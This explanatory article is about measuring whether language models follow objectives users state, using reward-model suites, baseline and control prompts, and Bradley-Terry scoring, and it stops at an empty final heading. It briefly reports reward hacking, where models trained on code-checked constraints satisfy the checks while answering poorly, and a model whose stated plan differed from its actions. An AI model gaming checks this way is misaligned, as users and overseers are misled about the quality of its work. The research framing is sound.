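# Whether language models follow the objective a user states, measured with reward models

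## What it means to follow a stated objective

Users tell a large language model what to write about, and often what to aim for, such as accuracy, brevity, humour or a gentle tone. An objective is a quality that a response can have more or less of, and the requested objective is the one the prompt tells the model to pursue. To test whether a model follows such requests, researchers can use separate models to score its responses on each objective, then check which scores change when the request changes.

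A single reply that fits an instruction is weak evidence that the model followed the instruction. Suppose we ask a model "Why is the sky blue?" three times, telling it first to be correct, then to be funny, then to be brief. The first reply explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, the second contains a decent joke, and the third is nine words long. The model would probably have explained the scattering correctly with no instruction. The joke may have appeared by chance, and the third reply may be short because the question only needs a sentence.

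Attributing any of this to the instruction requires more than one response to each prompt and a comparison with a baseline prompt that asks the same question without naming an objective. The other qualities of the response also matter, because a funny answer that is still right is a different result from one that is wrong and three times as long.

("Aim" is a thin word here. It makes no claim about what goes on inside the model, only about which way its responses shift when the prompt names an objective.)

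### Responses, scores and utilities

For each prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses. It writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and one is drawn at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Adding "be funny" to the prompt changes the distribution, and the model follows the instruction if the change shifts probability towards funnier responses.

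Researchers can't measure humour directly from a model's distribution over responses, so they sample responses and score them. A reward model learns from human or AI judgements to give a response a numerical score. Most reward models return one number for overall quality, which can't show whether a response scored well for being funny or for being brief. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training models from human feedback, Lambert lists what goes into that number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used.

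The measurement therefore needs a reward-model suite, which gives a separate score for each objective. The suite can be a set of reward models or one model with several outputs. ArmoRM, one of the reward models that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines, has 19 outputs, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, which it combines into a single score. The 19 separate scores are more useful here than the combined one.

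A utility is a number that measures how well a response meets one objective. The joke about beige may have a high utility under humour and a low one under brevity, but neither number measures whether it was a sensible thing to write. Expected utility is the average utility of a model's responses to a prompt, weighted by how likely the model is to give each one. If a model gives a response with a utility of 0.9 a quarter of the time and one with a utility of 0.1 the rest of the time, its expected utility is 0.3.

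Weighing outcomes by their probability goes back at least to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms (for example, they must be complete and not circular) can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Lambert objects that the human preferences behind reward models satisfy essentially none of the conditions, because they drift, depend on framing, can be circular, and have many dimensions that a reward model reduces to one. Scoring each objective separately reduces the last problem but not the others. A utility derived from a reward score is an estimate and may be a poor one.

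### Constraints, objectives and preferences

"Use under 100 words" is similar to "be brief", but it sets a limit that a program can check, so a response either passes or fails. Researchers have built benchmarks from constraints like this. IFEval, the first of them, has 541 prompts with one to three such constraints each, according to *LIFT* (2026). The appeal is that no human or model has to judge the response, since a word counter can check the limit, as *The Compliance Gap* (2026) notes.

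Code can check only a narrow range of instructions, because it can check only what appears in the text. It can't check, for example, whether a model followed an instruction to read each file individually. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced a harder successor to IFEval, acknowledges that many constraints that real users set have no easily verifiable answer.

A response can also pass the check and still be bad. For example, 99 words of nonsense would satisfy a request for fewer than 100 words. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that models trained with rewards for meeting code-checked constraints tend to meet the constraints but answer the question poorly.

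An instruction such as "be brief" can be followed to different degrees. A 30-word reply follows it more closely than a 60-word one, as long as it still answers the question. Humour is also a matter of degree, and so is correctness when a question has no single right answer. For these objectives, it is more useful to measure how far the responses moved from the baseline, and how far they could have moved, than to ask whether the model obeyed. For brevity, a word count can serve as a check alongside the reward score, but humour has no equivalent count.

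A model might also have preferences of its own, and a separate line of research looks for those. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed these to 23 language models in pairs and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the question with the options in both orders, so that each pair gave a probability of choosing one over the other. Then they looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Their statistical model gives each outcome $x$ a utility that varies at random around a mean $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then $\Phi(z)$, where

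$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

$z$ is the gap between the two means relative to their combined spread, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, converts it into a probability. That probability is one half when the means are equal and approaches one as the gap grows. If a single set of means and variances predicts the choices well, the preferences are consistent with one another.

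The larger models had coherent preferences. The chance that a model's preferences formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) fell below 1% in the largest models, which also named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time in open-ended questions. Some of the utilities were objectionable. Those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones.

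This is a different question from whether a model follows a stated objective, even though both lines of work use the word "utility". Nobody asked these 23 models to pursue anything. Their utilities are inferred from their own choices and apply to states of the world. With a stated objective, the user decides in advance what counts as good, and a separate scorer assigns a number to the response. A low humour score is therefore no evidence that a model dislikes jokes, and Mazeika and colleagues warn against conflating reward models with a language model's own values.

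A model can choose consistently between outcomes without writing better text to obtain the ones it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) elicited preferences from seven models by the same method, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of choices held out from the fit. The models were then given writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, framed as a competition. If the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of language-model judges, blind to the promised outcome, picked the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Adding a plain exhortation to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time, and the effect was reliable in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

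The prompt's explicit request changed the model's work, while the model's measured preferences had almost no effect on length or anything else. Some of that 76.8% may be due to length, because the exhortation made incident reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favour longer texts. The preferences also don't seem entirely stable, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the context of deployment changes how a model ranks countries.

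### Two ways to fail

Suppose telling a model to "be funny" barely raises the humour score. The model may have aimed for something else, such as a warm, chatty explanation with exclamation marks, or it may have tried to be funny and written bad jokes. The humour score is equally low in both cases, but the first problem calls for a clearer instruction or different training, and the second for a more capable model.

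*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) makes much the same distinction, between a model that has learned the wrong values and one that has the right values but fails to produce the responses that maximise them. Qian and He sampled 64 answers to each question and measured how far the average score fell short of a reference. On mathematics, scored against an answer key, the open model Qwen2.5-72B fell 0.042 short of a perfect 1 on school-level problems and 0.885 short on recent competition problems. Presumably the model's objective was the right answer in both cases, and the gap was larger on the competition problems because they were harder.

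Qian and He call the whole gap irrationality, which seems too strong. When the gap is measured from a perfect score, it includes every problem the model could not have solved under any conditions. Failing those problems is no more irrational than a student failing an olympiad paper that is too hard for them.

It is fairer to compare a model's performance with what the same model can do. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to build towers from simulated blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. They tested each sub-skill alone, calculated how well the model would do if it used those skills fully, and compared that with the tower it built. The simulation supplied the scores, so the test didn't need a reward model or judge. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task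 than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before moving on. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the method can still be used on newer models.

It also shows that the two failures can be hard to tell apart. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly. A model that measures only once could therefore be building towers badly, or it could be pursuing speed as well as towers, and its behaviour on this task is consistent with both.

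*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) told four models how heavily to penalize a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferred decision, then inferred from the models' diagnoses which penalties they were in effect using. The stated penalties usually moved the inferred ones in the right direction, though often too far or not far enough. In a minority of cases, the inferred penalties moved in the wrong direction.

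They then tried to predict how much each instruction would improve the decisions. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.56 when they assumed that the model had adopted the stated costs exactly, and at 0.91 when they used the costs it seemed to have adopted. Part of that increase comes from the method itself, because the second calculation takes its costs from the same decisions it then explains. Still, the increase suggests that much of the error came from how the model adopted the objective rather than from erratic decisions. The method relies on having only three possible actions per patient, and free text has no such short list of options.

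For free text, the pattern of a model's errors gives a clue to whether it is pursuing a different objective from the one stated. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias, which it interprets as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance, which is inconsistency across attempts. If a user asks for funny replies, a model that always writes warm, long ones shows bias, while one whose replies are very funny half the time and unfunny the other half shows variance.

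Bias doesn't prove that a model has the wrong aim, though. Arghal, Chen and colleagues note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that consistent failure may only reflect limited ability. For example, a model that can't write puns will fail at them every time. Errors that lean towards something identifiable are stronger evidence. When the researchers put a useless key in a maze, their agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. This is a good reason to score objectives that nobody requested as well. If humour scores stay flat while warmth scores rise, the model may have been aiming for warmth instead.

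### The measurement in order

1. Choose the objectives, and find a reward model, or one output of a reward model, for each.
2. Write every question once as a baseline prompt and once more for each objective, with that objective named.
3. Sample several responses to every prompt.
4. Score every response on every objective, including those its prompt didn't mention. These are raw scores, each on its reward model's own arbitrary scale.
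5. Rescale them into normalised scores, so that a change in humour and a change in brevity become comparable.
6. Average the normalised scores for each prompt. The average estimates the expected utility of the model's responses under each objective.
7. Subtract the baseline averages. The rise in the requested objective is the requested gain, and a change in any objective that the prompt didn't ask to change is a side effect. Selectivity is the requested gain minus the average change in the other objectives.
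8. Compare the expected utility with a stated reference, such as the best of many samples from the same model. The gap is the shortfall. A large one, when the best samples are good, means that the model can write what the user asked for and usually doesn't.
9. Check the scores against something other than a reward model: human readers, an answer key, a word count.

Three objectives, 100 questions and ten samples per prompt give 4,000 responses and 12,000 scores. The last step matters because steps 4 to 8 all assume that a response with a higher humour score is actually funnier. It is tempting to skip because the first eight steps produce a full set of results without it.

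## Stating the objective in the prompt

A response can get a low humour score because the prompt is vague. If the user asks for something "funny" without saying what they mean, the response may fit a sensible reading of the word and still score low on the humour reward model. Users can specify an objective with a name or a description. When there are several objectives, they can use a ranking, a set of weights or a formula to specify how much each should count.

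### Names and descriptions

The simplest request names only the quality the user wants, as in "be funny". This leaves open what kind of humour the user wants, how much of it, and what the model may sacrifice to get it. A physics lesson that ends with one pun meets the request, and so does a page of jokes that never explains the physics. Degree words such as "slightly" and "very" help a little with the amount, but "very funny" still has no fixed meaning. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) tested prompts with such words on GPT-4 and other models of the time.

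Models guess at requirements that a prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products). Each prompt stated some requirements and left out others, and scripts or language-model judges checked whether the responses met them. Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Even so, in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They guessed formatting requirements well but did poorly on conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather.

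The guesses also changed between versions of the same model. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. A test that only names the objective therefore partly measures a model's defaults, which may change with the next update.

Adding a description makes an objective less ambiguous, as in "Be funny: include a joke that a general reader would understand without help." In *UtilityMax Prompting*, Marom (2026) advises describing something observable wherever possible. "The user rates the recommendation 4 or higher" is better than "the recommendation is good" because it gives the model a clearer criterion to meet. Marom acknowledges that a narrow definition can miss part of what the user cares about.

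The prompt may also describe a different objective from the one the reward model measures. If the prompt asks for puns but the humour reward model learned from people who like dry wit, a language model that follows the prompt will score badly. The safest description is probably the one the annotators used to label the reward model's training data, if its developers have published it.

Trying to state every requirement in the prompt can also make a model less accurate. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on stated requirements could fall by 19% as a prompt included more of them.

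### Rankings and weights

Once a prompt names several objectives, they can conflict. "Be correct first, brief second and funny third" ranks the objectives but doesn't specify how much more one matters than the next. Read strictly, this is a lexicographic order, in which brevity matters only between equally correct answers, and humor only between answers that are also equally brief. *SPA* (2025), a method for training models to respect priorities such as harmlessness before helpfulness, starts from this reading. A model that followed this order would add three paragraphs of caveats to make an answer very slightly more correct. Few users want that. They usually mean that the answer should be correct enough, and the ranking doesn't specify how correct that is.

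Failing to say which objective takes priority also causes problems. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that reads a written principle before scoring responses. When the principle didn't say how to weigh correctness against verbosity, the model could struggle to identify the correct response. This result is for a model that scores responses, but a model that writes them faces the same ambiguity.

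A ranking also lists the objectives in some order, which can itself affect how well a model follows them. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) gave models instructions with seven constraints each, shuffled the constraints, and checked the results with a program. Llama 3 8B met 53% of the constraints when the easiest came first and 61% when the hardest came first. For constraints on the language of the reply, the rate rose from 28% to 67%, while for constraints on content it fell slightly. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to order. Still, a test of rankings should sometimes mention the objectives out of order ("brevity matters second, correctness matters first"), so that priority and position don't always match.

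Percentage weights are ambiguous, even though they look more exact. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) gives the example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". This could mean that harmlessness is four times as important as helpfulness, that the response should reach 80% of the harmlessness the model is capable of, or, less plausibly, that four sentences in five should be harmless. Lee and colleagues teach their model the intended meaning by training it on 0.8 times the harmlessness reward plus 0.2 times the helpfulness reward. Without that training, a model could follow any of these interpretations.

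Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* that a preference such as 70/30 can't be expressed naturally as a single instruction. The ratio is easy to write down, but Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) present some evidence in *MATO* that a model not trained to use such numbers follows them poorly. They put weights for helpfulness and humour in the prompt, moved from all of one to all of the other in steps of 20 percentage points, and scored the responses with a separate reward model for each quality. The responses scored well overall, but the trade-offs were poorly spread, so changing the weights gave poor control over the balance. Models trained to follow the weights shifted more smoothly between the two qualities but generally scored lower.

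### Formulas

A formula specifies how the objectives combine. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) uses a standing instruction that tells the model to maximise a "weighted rating", equal to helpfulness times one number plus verbosity times another. The plus sign shows that a gain in one objective can make up for a loss in the other, which percentages alone do not show. The formula still leaves out the units. If the model scores helpfulness out of five but measures verbosity in words, verbosity will dominate the rating almost regardless of the weights.

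UtilityMax Prompting is a more elaborate version. Marom starts from an influence diagram, a drawing of a decision with a node for the choice, nodes for the uncertain quantities that depend on it, and a node for the utility. Here the choice is the model's answer, $A$, and the uncertain quantities $X_1, \dots, X_n$ might be whether the answer is correct and whether the reader laughs. Marom prompts the model to find the answer with the highest expected utility.

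Estimating that in one go would be hard, so Marom allows only utilities whose expected value splits into parts:

$$V(A) = \sum_{k} \prod_{i} m_{ik}(A)$$

Here $V(A)$ is the expected utility of answer $A$, $m_{ik}(A)$ is the average, given that answer, of a number calculated from the quantity $X_i$ alone, and $k$ indexes the products being added. Because each average involves only one quantity, the model can estimate the averages separately, such as how likely the answer is to be correct or how likely the reader is to laugh, then multiply the averages within each product and add the products. The prompt contains instructions to list candidate answers, estimate the averages and compute the total for each, and return the answer with the highest total.

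Multiplying the parts of an objective makes every part necessary, since a zero anywhere makes the product zero, while adding them lets one part substitute for another. Marom's test is to imagine an answer that fails completely on one condition and excels on all the rest. If that answer would be unacceptable, the condition should be multiplied; otherwise it should be added. For a reply that should be correct, brief and funny, most people would presumably choose correctness × (brevity + humour).

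The split is valid if the quantities are independent for any given answer. Marom also allows some quantities to be preconditions for others, with the estimates adjusted to match. Suppose the model gives a reply a 50% chance of being true and a 50% chance of making the reader laugh. If these are independent, the chance of both is 25%. But if the reader will laugh only if the claim is false, the chance of both is zero, though the formula still gives 25%.

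Marom tested the method on MovieLens 1M, a collection of film ratings by real users. The models saw the first 100 films a user had rated and had to recommend ten of the next 50 the user had watched, given that the user wanted comedy and romance. They saw neither the ratings of those 50 films nor any genre labels. A recommendation counted as a hit only if the film belonged to both genres and the user had rated it 4 or 5. Each model answered 20 times for each of 20 users.

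There were three prompts. The plain one stated that the user was in the mood for comedy and romance films, and the forceful one added that the model must not suggest anything outside those genres. The UtilityMax prompt was an instruction to maximise the product of a film's expected rating, its probability of being a comedy and its probability of being a romance. In the table, precision is the share of the ten recommendations that were hits. Ranking quality (NDCG, maximum 1) also gives credit for putting the hits near the top.

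| Model | Measure | Plain | Forceful | UtilityMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Precision | 0.418 | 0.421 | 0.471 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ranking quality | 0.570 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.532 | 0.518 | 0.578 |
| GPT-5.4 | Ranking quality | 0.739 | 0.712 | 0.788 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Precision | 0.417 | 0.449 | 0.496 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ranking quality | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.667 |

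The formula did best in every comparison, improving on the plain prompt by 7% to 19%, and the gains in ranking quality were statistically significant for all three models. Forceful wording helped Gemini and slightly hurt GPT-5.4.

It is less clear that the mathematics caused the improvement. "Comedy and romance films" can mean romantic comedies or a mix of comedies and romances. Only films in both genres counted, and only the UtilityMax prompt made that clear, by multiplying the two probabilities. It was also the only prompt that gave the model a procedure to work through. Marom didn't test the UtilityMax prompt against one that said in ordinary English that every film must be both a comedy and a romance and asked the model to check each candidate on both points, which would have been a fairer comparison.

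The outcome here is also recommendation accuracy, measured against real ratings, rather than a reward score. Choosing from 50 films is a much more orderly problem than choosing among all the replies a model could write, and the experiment gives no evidence that a formula makes prose funnier. Marom adds that the method depends on good probability estimates from the model, and that a weaker model might do worse with it than with plain language.

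### Control prompts

The effect of a request is measured by comparing responses to different prompts, so the comparison prompts matter as much as the request does. The most basic control is a baseline prompt that omits the request, because models can meet an objective unasked. Luo and colleagues assigned four preferences to each question and had GPT-4o grade each response from 1 to 5 on each preference. When the prompt stated the preferences, 70% of responses from the open model Qwen3-8B scored at least 3 on all four, compared with 43% when it didn't.

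*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) gives a stronger example, in which language models choose among options such as flights or headphones to suit a user's stated taste. Deleting the user's statement made no clear difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in most settings. A test using only the full prompt would have made the statement seem responsible for good choices that the model mostly made without it.

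In the second control, the prompt states an irrelevant objective, such as British spelling. This control is needed because any added instruction makes the prompt longer and may change the tone of the reply. If humour scores rise as much after a request for British spelling as after "be funny", the request for humour doesn't explain the rise. The prompts for the other objectives can't fully replace this control, because "be brief" may affect humour. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), which measures text with rules rather than reward models, found that such side effects are pervasive even in strong models.

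A fair test also needs several paraphrases of each request. Pan and colleagues asked a small Llama model questions about climate policy and told it to emphasise one of four values, such as social equity. They gave the instruction as the value's name alone, the name with a description, or a persona ("You are an environmental justice advocate..."). A language-model judge compared each response with one written without the instruction. The net effect, a measure similar to selectivity, was how often the instructed response put more emphasis on the requested value, minus the average for the other three values. It was 12.6 percentage points with the name alone, 21.5 with the description and 29.2 with the persona. For social equity alone, it ranged from 8 to 43 points.

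These aren't strict paraphrases, since the description and the persona add information, but they are all natural ways to make the same request. A researcher who picked one would have reported an effect more than twice as large as a researcher who picked another. It is better to write several versions with the same content, average over them and report the spread. A difference between two models doesn't mean much if it is smaller than the difference between two wordings.

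### A general call for effort

Telling a model to "be correct" might work only because the model treats it as a general request to take care. The control for this is a prompt that asks for the model's best work without naming an objective. Zhou and Ackerman show how much difference such a prompt can make, in the experiment that also tested whether models write better for outcomes they prefer.

The seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and English translations of Chinese passages. Three blind judges decided each comparison by majority vote. In the effort test, both prompts promised that a winning text would fund healthcare at a children's hospital, but only one also urged the model to do well. Excluding ties, the text from that prompt won 84% of the comparisons for essays, 81% for both grant abstracts and incident reports, and 62% for translations. Even calling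 the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced the better text 61% of the time.

Promising a preferred outcome produced no reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, and a larger gap between the preferred and dispreferred outcomes did not help. The judges tied on more than half of these pairs, as one would expect if the promise made no difference.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the models ignored the sentence about the outcome. They used prompts that promised to fund something harmful, and compared the results with those from a competition prompt that promised nothing. Excluding refusals, the text written for a harmful cause won 40.5% of the time, and 30% for grant abstracts, which were also about 20 words shorter. So a sentence in that position can change the quality of the work, at least when it describes something that training has probably taught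 the model to avoid.

Another objection is that the models were already doing their best, even for outcomes they ranked low, so a better outcome couldn't improve the result. Zhou and Ackerman respond by comparing the texts written for preferred outcomes with the same baseline that the exhortation had easily beaten. The texts for preferred outcomes won 48.6% of the time, no better than chance. Since the exhortation had improved on the baseline, there was clearly room for improvement, so this seems to me a good answer for these four tasks. It wouldn't carry over to a task on which exhortation makes no difference.

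A rise in the correctness score after "be correct" is therefore evidence of following the objective only to the extent that it exceeds the rise after "do your best". Essays written after an exhortation like this were longer and argued in more depth, so many reward models would probably score them higher on several objectives at once. The experiment didn't measure how much higher, because its judges were language models, not reward models.

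The controls triple the size of the test. Each question needs 12 prompts: nine for the three objectives in three wordings each, plus a baseline, an irrelevant objective and a request for effort. With 100 questions and ten samples per prompt, that makes 12,000 responses and 36,000 scores.

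## Scoring responses with a suite of reward models

Reward models can score thousands of responses automatically. A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a score for a whole response instead of probabilities for the next token. Developers train it on either comparisons between two responses or ratings of single responses. That choice affects which scores a researcher can subtract from one another.

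### Training on comparisons

Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Most reward models learn from these choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that links paired comparisons to scores. If $R(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}$$

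Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. It does so by reducing a loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$$

Here $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the gap shrinks or reverses.

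*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether reward models notice small errors, reports scores for three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct one-sentence answer scored 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that an annotator prefers the correct answer is 50.2% against the short wrong one and 45.5% against the long wrong one. If an annotator chose the correct answer over the long wrong one, the loss for that pair would be 0.79, compared with 0.69 if the scores were equal, and training would raise the correct answer's score relative to the other.

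The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding five points to every score for only one prompt would leave it unchanged. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

### Training on ratings

HelpSteer2 is a dataset for training reward models on ratings. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness. Quality control removed about half of the annotations, which left 21,362 rated responses, two for each prompt.

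A reward model trained on this data has five outputs, one per attribute. Training reduces the squared error between each output $R_k$ and the human rating $r_k$:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{5}\left(R_k(x,y)-r_k\right)^2$$

Because the ratings fix the level of the scores, a 3 for correctness should mean the same on every prompt. Ratings also preserve information that comparisons lose. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that when ratings are converted into comparisons, a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

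Annotators rated some of the five attributes more reliably than others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Ratings of helpfulness and correctness also correlated at 0.94, so a suite that includes both almost counts one quality twice. A request for correctness would then appear to have a large side effect on helpfulness and artificially lower selectivity. Verbosity correlated at only 0.06 with helpfulness, so it works better as a separate objective.

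A reward model trained on separate ratings for each attribute may not measure those attributes separately. Liu and colleagues plotted the correctness and verbosity scores of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2. The correctness scores clearly separated good responses from bad ones only on safety prompts. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

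### One score per objective

The most direct suite has a separate reward model for each objective, as in the work by Luo and colleagues on trading helpfulness against humour. It can cover any objective for which someone has collected judgements. If nobody has, each new objective needs its own data and training run. Using public reward models avoids this work, but the researcher has to accept whatever their annotators understood by "funny". Different models' scores are also on unrelated scales. *reward-lens* (2026) found that the typical score gap between better and worse responses was about a hundred times larger in one popular reward model than in ArmoRM.

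ArmoRM combines the whole suite in one model, which produces all 19 scores in one pass over a response. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters unchanged and fitted a new output layer to ratings from eight datasets. They used linear regression, which ran on a CPU, so adding an objective would take little computation, though it would still need ratings.

The list of objectives is fixed, however, and rather lopsided. Five outputs come from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, and share its attribute names. Five more cover instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and an overall score. Another five apply to code, one measures safety, and three are further measures of overall quality. None measures humour. Some outputs have nearly the same meaning but come from different raters. For example, human annotators rated "correctness" and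 GPT-4 rated "truthfulness".

Most of ArmoRM's outputs also rise with verbosity. Before combining them into an overall score, Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple that brings its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset. Researchers who use the outputs individually should probably make the same correction, because otherwise asking for longer answers may seem to improve almost every score. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses the outputs individually, scoring trained models on five of them, three of which were not used in training.

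A third option is a reward model, such as *RewardAnything*, that reads a written principle. Given a question and a group of responses, it writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the responses. It can attempt to score against any objective someone can describe, without new training. This makes it slower than an ordinary reward model because it has to generate the reasoning, but leaving the reasoning out cut its accuracy from 82% to 74%. Scoring a group at once saves some of that time, because ten responses need one call instead of ten to score them separately or 45 to compare every pair. A response's score may depend on the others in its group, so baseline and requested responses should be scored together.

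The test behind those accuracy figures used 50 principles that RewardAnything had not seen in training. RewardAnything ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 63% to 71% for three ordinary reward models and 82.5% for GPT-4.1, which judged the pairs using the same principles. The scores for RewardAnything and GPT-4.1 are probably too high. GPT-4.1 was one of four language models whose consensus determined the correct rankings, although human annotators checked them, and RewardAnything was trained on rankings made in much the same way.

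Some objectives, such as a particular kind of dry wit, are easier to show than to describe. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model that can be given such an objective through example comparisons in its input.

The remaining option is to prompt a general language model to act as judge. It has the same wide coverage as a principle-reading reward model and needs no training, but every judgement requires a call to what is often a much larger model. The prompt has to keep the judge to a single objective. The prompt in *Omni-Reward* (2025) gives a criterion and tells the judge to ignore everything else, including overall quality. The prompt in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) also requires a short reason that cites evidence from each response, and allows a tie. Both prompts have the judge compare two responses, so getting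 a score for each response requires either combining many comparisons or changing the prompt.

Reward models are sometimes more accurate than language model judges. On RewardBench, a general test of which response is better, ArmoRM's combined score was right 89.0% of the time, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. Those are 2024 models, and newer judges may well do better. Still, specialised training seems to help most for judging general quality, while the ability to read a criterion seems to matter more when the objective is unusual.

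A mixed suite is the practical way to score the three objectives in the running example. ArmoRM or a HelpSteer2 model can score correctness, and a verbosity output with its sign reversed can score brevity. Humour needs its own reward model, a written principle or a judge.

### What the scorer sees

A reward model scores a response together with a prompt, and the researcher chooses which prompt to give it. If the language model received "Why is the sky blue? Be funny.", the researcher could give the reward model the whole prompt or only "Why is the sky blue?"

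If a humour reward model is given the question and reply without the user's instruction, it gives a joke the same score whether or not the user asked for one. The researcher can then compare the humour scores of replies to "be funny" with those of baseline replies to measure the requested gain, and make the same comparison for replies to "be brief" to measure a side effect. The unknown constant in Bradley-Terry scores cancels out in both comparisons because the reward model is given the same prompt each time.

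If a reward model is given the user's instruction, it may score how well the response follows that instruction instead of the quality it is meant to measure. A general reward model should score a joke above a plain explanation when its input includes "be funny", and would probably do the reverse when it doesn't. Including the instruction is useful for detailed requests. If the user asks for dry humour without puns, a reward model given only the question and the response can't detect that a pun breaks the rules.

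The tempting mistake is to score each response with the prompt that produced it. Let $q$ be the question, $i$ the instruction, $y_0$ a baseline response and $y_i$ a response to the instruction. A Bradley-Terry score is $R(x,y)=s(x,y)+c(x)$, where $s$ depends on the response and $c$ is an arbitrary constant for the prompt. The apparent gain is then

$$R(q{+}i,\,y_i)-R(q,\,y_0)=s(q{+}i,\,y_i)-s(q,\,y_0)+c(q{+}i)-c(q)$$

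The last two terms don't depend on either response, so the model could appear to gain a point even if it wrote the same words in both cases.

Training a reward model on ratings removes the arbitrary constant, but the model may still apply different standards to different prompts. For example, it could treat 60 words as short for an open question but long when the prompt includes "be brief". A language model that followed that instruction by cutting its answer from 200 words to 60 might then get less credit than it deserves.

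The solution is to show the reward model the same prompt for both responses, even though the language model saw different ones. With the instruction visible both times, $R(q{+}i,\,y_i)-R(q{+}i,\,y_0)$ estimates how much better a response written for the instruction meets it than one written without it. This method can also compare two language models that answered the same request, or a typical response with the best of many samples. It can't compare how well a model follows "be funny" with how well it follows "be brief", because those are different prompts.

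A judge, or a reward model that reads a written principle, can take the objective as its scoring criterion and see the prompt without the objective. It can then score every response, including the baseline, on the same criterion, such as "how funny is this reply?" These scores are the better main result for simple objectives. When the request has details, it is worth adding obedience scores, which measure how well the response follows the request. If humour rises but obedience doesn't, the model was probably funny in a way the user didn't ask for.

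### How well scorers adapt to a stated preference

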